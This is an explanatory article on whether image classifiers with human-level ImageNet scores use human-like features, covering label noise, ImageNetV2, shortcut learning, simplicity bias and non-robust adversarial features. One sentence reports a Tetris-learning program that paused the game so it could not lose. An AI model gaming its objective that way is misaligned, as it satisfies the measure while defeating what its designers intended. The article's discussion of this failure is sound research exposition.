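# Human-level test performance in neural networks and whether they use the features people use

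## What a human-level test score shows and leaves open

A system has "human-level" performance on a task when it makes no more mistakes than people do on the same test. Neural networks reached this level in classifying photographs in about 2015. Yet networks with excellent scores can fail on pictures that people find easy, such as a photograph with some grain added or one whose pixels someone has changed by amounts too small to see. Researchers disagree about what these failures imply. Networks may recognise a dog by roughly the same properties that people use and have only minor flaws, or they may rely on other properties that happen to accompany dogs in the test pictures.

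A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In image classification, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a label such as "dog". During training, an algorithm goes through labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Training produces a *decision rule*, which maps every possible input to an answer. A *feature* is a property of the input that a decision depends on, such as an object's outline or the background colour.

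To check the rule, researchers run the network on images that were not used in training. They usually split one collection at random, so that the training and test images come from the same distribution. Such test images are called *i.i.d. test data* (for "independent and identically distributed") or in-distribution data. Images that differ systematically from the training images, for example because they are blurry or come from a different make of camera, are called *out-of-distribution* or *o.o.d. data*. The best-known claims of human-level vision are based on results on i.i.d. data.

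### The human baseline on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual competition that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Entrants could offer five labels for each test image, and their *top-5 error* was the share of images for which none of the five matched the official label. Top-1 accuracy, the other common measure, counts only the first guess. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

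These numbers are usually compared with a human error rate from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014). The researchers had two expert annotators choose five categories per image on a web page that showed the test image next to the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The first annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. For years, "human error on ImageNet" meant the error of this one well-practised person. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong, in almost half of those cases by failing to spot the right category on the list.

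He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than the human one. That figure came from six networks combined; the best single network had an error of 5.71% on a different set of held-out images. The margin over the human annotator was 0.16 points, well within the sampling error of about 1.1 points either way on 1,500 images. The exact date of the crossing matters little, because a successor, ResNet, reduced the error to 3.57% in the same year's competition. He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

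The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors by hand and attributed 21% of GoogLeNet's to small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% to photographs with colour or contrast filters. They attributed none of the first annotator's errors to either cause. Fine distinctions between species and breeds (ImageNet has about 120 kinds of dog) accounted for 37% of that annotator's errors and 7% of the network's. GoogLeNet missed roughly 100 of the 1,500 images and the annotator roughly 76, but they had only 30 misses in common.

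### People and networks on a second test set

ImageNet gives each picture one official label, although a photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. A network that answers "screen" when the label is "desk" loses a point for a correct answer. Allowing five guesses per image removes much of that unfairness, but it also gives networks credit for distinctions they can't make. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network that can recognize a turtle but not which kind it is can list all five and get full marks.

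Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, set out to make a fairer comparison. Three of them marked every distinct answer that 72 published networks had given on 40,683 images as right or wrong, so that an image could have several correct labels. About 18% of the original images had more than one. Under this *multi-label accuracy*, the median network scored 8.9 points higher than on top-1 and 7.4 points lower than on top-5. Five of the researchers then trained for two months, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and labelled 2,000 images. Three of the five had seen those images during the earlier review and had stayed away from the data for six months to forget them. The other two had never seen them, and did as well or better.

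Half of the 2,000 images came from a newer test set, ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates, and crowd workers with the same instructions. Every network they tested scored lower on the new images than on the original ones, by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on the main version of the set. The best network fell from 83% to 72%.

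A decade of tuning to the old test images does not seem to explain why the networks scored lower on the new ones. If it did, the newest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

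The test was harder, at least for networks. The table gives multi-label accuracy, in per cent, from Shankar and colleagues' experiment. FixRes, the strongest network, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as ImageNet.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
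| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original images, FixRes scored in the middle of the human range. On ImageNetV2, all five people scored higher than FixRes, because their scores changed by less than a point while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. Without the 410 animal categories, every person scored higher than every network on both sets. The hardest images also differed for people and networks. Ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, were mislabeled by all five people. The 27 images that all 72 networks mislabeled were mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail.

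*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the scoring rather than to a failure of the networks. ImageNetV2 has a larger share of pictures with more than one valid label, and single-label scoring can mark a valid answer wrong. The numbers above partly support this explanation, since the loss shrinks from 11–14 points to 5–8 when several labels count as correct. The remaining loss still needs an explanation, because people do not show it.

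Labeling problems still make the highest scores hard to interpret. By 2022 the best networks scored above 97% on the multi-label images, but *When does dough become a bagel?* found that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were valid answers, while human reviewers judged about 40% to be plainly wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect and found that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. With so many labeling errors, a gap of one or two percentage points between a person and a network is weak evidence about the ability of either.

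### Why the score cannot identify the features

Even if the labels were perfect and a network's score exactly matched people's, it would still be unclear which features the network used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) contains an example small enough to work through.

They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so they contained more white pixels. At least three decision rules therefore get every training image right. One goes by shape, another counts white pixels, and another looks at the location. A test set from the same source preserves both coincidences, so all three rules get full marks there as well. Adding more such images is no help, because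 the rules never disagree on them. To tell the rules apart, one needs an image that breaks a coincidence:

| Test image | Answer by shape | Answer by white pixels | Answer by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large star, top right (as in training) | star | star | star |
| Large star, top left | star | star | moon |
| Very small star, top right | star | moon | star |

When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to predict category from location.

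Nothing in the training data counted against that rule. The training set would have looked exactly the same if "star" had meant "thing in the top right or bottom left", even though people assume the task is about shape. The training procedure and the network's design determine which rule it learns. This network was fully connected, so it had separate weights for each pixel position and could easily learn where things are. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented it from learning this rule.

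They sort decision rules into four levels, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer *star* if there is a white pixel" belongs here, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some of these *overfit*: they get the training images right and fail on new images from the same distribution.
3. Rules that also solve i.i.d. test data. Shape, pixel count and location all reach this level.
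4. The intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. data. Here that is shape.

A *shortcut* is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth. It works on i.i.d. test data but fails on o.o.d. data where the intended rule would work. A high test score, even at or above human level, shows that a network has reached the third level, but not whether it has reached the fourth. The line between these two levels depends on people's intentions, as Geirhos and colleagues say, and in practice also on which o.o.d. tests people have run.

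### Equal scores, different rules

In the toy example one can list the competing rules. With real photographs nobody can, but it is possible to show that there are many. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the expected loss of a rule $f$ on the training distribution $P$,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

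where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different rules whose $R_P$ is about equally low. Training and i.i.d. testing both go by $R_P$, so neither gives any reason to prefer one of these rules to another, and arbitrary details decide which one comes out.

To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet. Only the random seed, which fixes such things as the starting weights, differed between runs. They then ran *stress tests*, which use images to probe a specific kind of behaviour. Some used ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as simulated snow or coarse pixelation to the ImageNet test images. Another used ObjectNet, which has photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

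On ordinary ImageNet images the 50 copies had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not usefully predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, against 25% for ImageNet images of the same categories. Some of that increase is expected, since accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26% and copies can be wrong in many different ways. But the copies' accuracies also varied more than they would if errors were randomly scattered, which was not true on ImageNet. A much larger network, pre-trained on far more images, had higher scores throughout but still varied from copy to copy. Across 30 versions, its mean accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary images, with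 a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% under a severe change of contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The ResNet-50 copies averaged 19.7% accuracy on the pixelated images, with a spread of 2.4 points, so even a lucky seed came nowhere near the original 76%. Chance in training explains the differences between copies, but the large drop in all of them must come from something they share, such as the data, the design of the network or the difficulty of the images.

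### Distortions and adversarial perturbations

*Distortions* such as pixelation, noise and blur change an image without being designed to fool a particular network, whereas an *adversarial perturbation* is a small change computed to make a network answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the first examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the discovery. They took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ with $f(x+r)=l$, keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. They found barely visible changes that worked for every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled quite different pictures as ostriches, although each was almost identical to its original.

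Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but a network still got half of them right. The adversarial changes also carried over to other networks to some extent, so they cannot be accidents of one training run. Digits altered to fool one network fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, and the changes could also work on a network trained on a separate set of images.

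Later work usually turns the search around. It fixes a maximum size $\varepsilon$ and looks for the change within that limit that does the most damage:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\|\delta\|$ for the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single pixel. *Adversarial training* builds this search into the training of the network:

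$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the inner maximum. With the maximum included, each training step first looks for a perturbation of each image that raises the loss, holding the weights fixed, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The search only approximates the maximum, because finding the exact one for a deep network is too hard.

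Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the early results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. The experiments don't establish that much. A successful perturbation shows that the network's answer depends on something people barely respond to, but this could be either a quirk of the data set or a real property of dogs and ostriches that people don't notice.

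### Four views

Geirhos and colleagues defend the shortcut view, which holds that networks pass i.i.d. tests using rules that rely on coincidences in the data, and fail when those coincidences are absent. Others hold that the strange features are genuine because they predict the correct label on new images from the same source, and that they look like errors only because people cannot see them. More optimistic researchers expect the gap to close because they think networks come to share human features as they improve, with larger models and richer training data. Still others argue that part of the apparent difference comes from the experiments, which have often given people and networks different tasks under different conditions.

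## The view that networks rely on shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks have the same cause: training found an easier way to score well than the one people intended. An image classifier misses a cow because the cow is standing on a beach. A hiring tool at Amazon ranked men above women, and removing applicants' names did not help, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, still revealed their gender. A program that had to learn Tetris paused the game so that it could not lose.

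### Where shortcuts come from

Their explanation has two parts, one about data and one about training. A data set can contain a *shortcut opportunity*, a property that predicts the label but is not what people mean by it. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in which networks failed to recognise cows in unexpected places such as a beach. A network may also make the opposite error and label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

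Their medical example comes from Zech and colleagues (2018), whose network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

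Classifier training is *discriminative*, which means that it rewards any feature that separates the categories in the data. A network can identify cows without learning what a whole cow looks like, or how its legs, outline and hide go together. Once one feature separates the categories, training does little to make the network learn the others. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages networks to stop learning when they have found a simple predictor. In extreme cases, a decision depends on a single pixel.

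A network that relies on a shortcut still generalises, but in ways people did not intend. For example, some networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar".

### Cows and camels

A shortcut can even score higher than the intended rule on an i.i.d. test. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a data set stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. Some animals are far away or half hidden, so the best available shape rule is right 93% of the time. A rule that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right 95% of the time.

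| Test images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 95% | 93% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 93% |
| Every background swapped | 5% | 93% |

Swapping the backgrounds puts the typical cows on sand and the few unusual ones on grass, so the background rule classifies only the unusual ones correctly. But on the i.i.d. test the rule scores two points higher, so a researcher who picks the network with the best score will pick the one that ignores the animals.

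Using both cues does not necessarily improve accuracy. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 11.3% of the i.i.d. images, and the background rule is right in 59% of those cases. A network given only the two answers should always follow the background, though it could do better if it were also told which views of the animal were clear. The shape rule matches the background rule's accuracy once only about 2.2% of the test images have swapped backgrounds.

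If people classify these pictures by shape and score 93%, the network has beaten human level without using any information from the animals themselves. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the *same strategy assumption*, which is inferring a human-like method from human-like performance. They describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle colour differences, despite having crude colour vision at best, but were actually smelling the paint. This story comes from a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers, adds the case of four pigeons trained to diagnose breast cancer from images. Although their pooled answers were 99% correct, nobody expects pigeons to replace radiologists.

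Under Morgan's Canon, a rule in comparative psychology, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a simpler one explains its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with networks. This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits a network with a more sophisticated process, but it is not evidence that a given network uses a shortcut.

### Which cue a network learns

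In the cow example the background was the better predictor. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied which cue a network learns when several are equally good. Their training images showed simple figures on a black background, in three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each cue alone gave the right answer every time. The test images combined the cues in new ways to show which one a network had learned.

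A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, all learned to use colour. When the researchers counted answers by colour as correct, accuracy was near 100%. When they counted answers by any other cue as correct, the fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3%, the chance level. The convolutional network also learned to use size, shape and orientation to some extent, ranked in that order. The ranking of cues hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights.

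To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network must be to learn each cue. They trained narrower and wider versions of one convolutional network and looked for the smallest with a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no version they tried learned it fully.

They connect this order to a theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a rule $f$ has an approximate upper limit,

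$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Complex rules are therefore rare among all possible settings of the weights, and training is more likely to end at a simple one. As a check, the researchers disturbed the weights of trained networks and trained them again. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while networks that had used another cue drifted towards colour. The match with the complexity ranking was imperfect, since shape withstood disturbance better than size did.

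They also trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally good cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that they also used something the researchers had not labelled.

The tendency to learn simple rules, or *simplicity bias*, can be so strong that networks ignore other good evidence. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car in one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck in the other. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles,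 so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

In another of their experiments, the simple feature was also the less predictive one. Each example was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one number predicted the class with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only through a rule with six thresholds. Small networks used only the simple number and classified about 95% of the test examples correctly. When the researchers removed that number, the same networks reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on i.i.d. data, an effect that the cow calculation leaves out.

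Shah and colleagues suggest that the same bias makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A small change to one feature is enough to fool a network that uses only that feature, whereas an attacker has to change many features to fool a network that averages the evidence from them. Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fooled a network on many of the digit-and-vehicle images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digits. Perturbations might also carry over from one network to another because different networks learn the same simple feature. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks made the networks use the complex features.

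These results come from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that they extend to other data sets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use odd composite images in such experiments because the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and the features in these constructed images are easy to define.

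### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one reason why a network might learn one feature rather than another. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

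$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears. The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They counted a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only if it exceeded that classifier's.

When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks still leaned on the shortcut if it was 64 times as strong in the input. Deeper networks did so more. Purely linear networks had little bias. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative), Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for relying more on the shortcut than on the core feature:

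$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c.$$

The number $\mu$ grows with predictivity, from about 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time to about 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. By this formula, the bias is toward the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, which may be very small near that point.

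In pictures, a feature that covers more pixels is more available. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. This may be why backgrounds influence networks so strongly, since they often take up more of a photograph than the animal does.

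They found the same pattern with photographs of birds against land or water, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive during training, the network misclassified many more birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the increase was much greater than for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images rose again when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. A network could therefore rely on the grass in the cow example even if shape were the better predictor.

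In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learned the features that accounted for a large share of the differences between images. Colour was one such feature in a set of red and green handwritten digits, where it matched the label 90% of the time and accounted for about 25% of the variance in the raw data.

Some shortcuts are much harder to spot than a background. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed each frequency in turn and recorded how much this raised a network's loss on each class. They then filtered out all but the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class.

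When images were filtered to leave only the zebra frequencies, ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras in a ten-class version of ImageNet. It also labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras, up from 0.2% without the filter. ResNet-50, a larger network, depended much less on the zebra frequencies but had a similar shortcut for airliners. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely on shape, removed the zebra shortcut but created one for Siamese cats. With only the cat frequencies left, that network recognised 98% of the cats and labelled 55% of the other pictures as cats.

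### Failures without a coincidence in the data

Networks can also fail on o.o.d. data when the background never helped them. In the model that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, analyse, an image is a sum of core features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not:

$$x = \sum_{j\in \text{core}} y\,z_j m_j + \sum_{j\in \text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

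The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $m_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is its strength. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network, trained in the usual way, learns the background features along with the core ones, even though the background has no relation to the label and using it gains the network nothing. Each unit comes to respond mainly to one class. Training that strengthens a unit's response to the core features of that class also strengthens its response to the backgrounds in those images. A new background can then change the unit's output and cause errors.

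They also trained new networks to copy the representations (patterns of internal activity) of networks that do well on o.o.d. data, including CLIP, which learned from a very large and varied collection of captioned images. The copies did about as well as the originals on i.i.d. data, but on o.o.d. versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Shortcuts in the originals' representations cannot easily explain the other half, because those shortcuts should have harmed the copies and the originals about equally.

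These results limit the claim that shortcut learning is the common cause. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut purely by test results, so the copies count as having learned one. But a definition this broad covers such failures whatever produced them, so calling them shortcuts does not explain them. The cow and pneumonia cases occur because training exploits a coincidence in the data, and there is no such coincidence in Zhang and colleagues' model.

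### Human intentions and human shortcuts

Critics can object that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues concede. The objection is weak for the pneumonia detector, since a metal token has no bearing on an individual patient's lungs. It is stronger for cow recognition, because grass is real evidence that an animal is a cow.

Sometimes it is doubtful that the intended answer is the right one. Wang and colleagues tested their ten-class networks on pictures of horses and counted "zebra" as the right answer because the two animals have similar shapes. ResNet-18 answered "zebra" for only 3% of the horses, which they attribute to a shortcut based on stripes. But one could equally well argue that "zebra" is the wrong answer, since horses have no stripes.

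Geirhos and colleagues respond by recommending out-of-distribution tests that have a well-defined intended solution, a requirement that would exclude the horse test. They also recommend tests on which most current networks struggle. Tests chosen for their difficulty are useful for finding failures, but they cannot measure how common failures are in ordinary use.

People and animals also take shortcuts. Students who learn by rote can do well in multiple-choice exams. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, although their answers depend much less on context than networks' answers do.

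Geirhos and colleagues suspect that all learning systems take shortcuts, so they see these parallels as support for their view. But if people also take shortcuts, shortcut learning alone cannot explain why networks fail on pictures that people find easy. An explanation also has to cover why networks and people rely on different cues. For example, different features may be easy for each to extract, or they may have learned from different examples.

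### Larger and more varied training sets

On the shortcut view, training on a thousand times as many cows and camels in the same proportions would not change which features a network uses, just as adding more stars and moons would not. Showing the animals on more varied ground does help. Once fewer than 93% of them stand on their usual ground, shape predicts the animal better than the background does, although the results on availability suggest that a network might still use the background when the percentage is somewhat lower.

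Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities. In The Gradient, three of them predict that better networks will exploit ever subtler shortcuts, and they doubt that anyone will fully solve the problem. If they are right, networks should improve on known o.o.d. tests as training data come to cover them, but fail in new ways elsewhere. The prediction of new failures is hard to refute, because a network that passes every existing test may still fail the next one.

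The order of the training data may also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks relied less on a texture cue, or started relying on it later, if it predicted the label poorly early in training. Further training on data full of the shortcut could quickly undo this benefit. Varied initial training may therefore give little lasting protection if developers then adapt the network to a narrow data set.

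Zhang and colleagues describe pre-training on more diverse data as the most effective known way to improve out-of-distribution performance. They add that it blurs the meaning of "out-of-distribution", since a broader training set may already include pictures like those in the test. This overlap probably does not fully explain the improvement. They cite a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who removed such pictures from CLIP's training data and found that its robustness persisted.

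## The view that networks use real features people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label in new images as well as in the training images. People do not notice these patterns, but training does not favor the features people do notice, such as a tail or a pair of ears. On this account, an adversarial perturbation works by replacing the faint patterns of one class with those of another. On the shortcut view, by contrast, a network that fails has relied on a coincidence, such as the grass under most cows.

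### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, for instance a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it goes with the label on average:

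$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still goes with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

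An example from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, shows how a feature can be both highly accurate and very fragile. Suppose that each input contains 10,000 independent numbers, or coordinates, each with a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate on its own is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right with probability

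$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(0.03,\,0.01^2)>0\big]=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is tiny compared with the coordinate's ordinary variation, but all the shifts are in the same direction, so the average also moves by 0.06, from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. Accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)\approx 0.13\%$. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift by tossing a coin, the shifts would nearly cancel and accuracy would stay at 99.86%. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between adversarial changes and random noise in handwritten digits.

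Tsipras and colleagues add one strong coordinate, which equals $y$ with 95% probability and $-y$ otherwise. The table compares this coordinate with the average, using the definitions above.

| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | $\mathbb{E}[y f]$ | $\mathbb{E}[y f]$ under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

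Training for accuracy produces a rule that relies mainly on the average, while adversarial training produces one that relies mainly on the strong coordinate and is less accurate on ordinary inputs. No rule can combine the accuracy of the first with the robustness of the second. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a rule with an error rate of $e$ on ordinary inputs classifies at most a fraction $19e$ of attacked inputs correctly, so a rule with 99% accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack. More data or a larger network wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

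They offer this as a reason why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images when training data are plentiful. It might also explain why networks outscore people on some benchmarks, if networks use brittle features that people ignore. It is uncertain whether real photographs impose such a limit. People may be a counterexample, and Ilyas and colleagues describe similar artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists but ordinary training fails to find it.

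### Two altered training sets

To look for such features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their first set was meant to contain only robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations $g(x)$ of its last layer before the output for each training picture $x$. They then started from a different picture, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels to produce an image $x_r$ with nearly the same activations:

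$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The new image received the label of $x$. Anything left of the random starting picture could not help predict that label, so the useful features should mostly have been those the robust network used.

A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on unaltered test pictures. It also had considerable accuracy under attack, although less than the robust network. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 85%, according to a later summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network, a network trained on the resulting images had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the weights of the network that had produced them.

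The second construction was meant to leave only non-robust features useful:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "frog". Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer "frog".
3. Label the perturbed picture "frog". To a person it is simply a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network on such pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

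In one version the researchers chose the target class at random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the other they used a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog "frog". A network that learned from this second version to go by the visible animal would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost every test picture wrong. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad classes.

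| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

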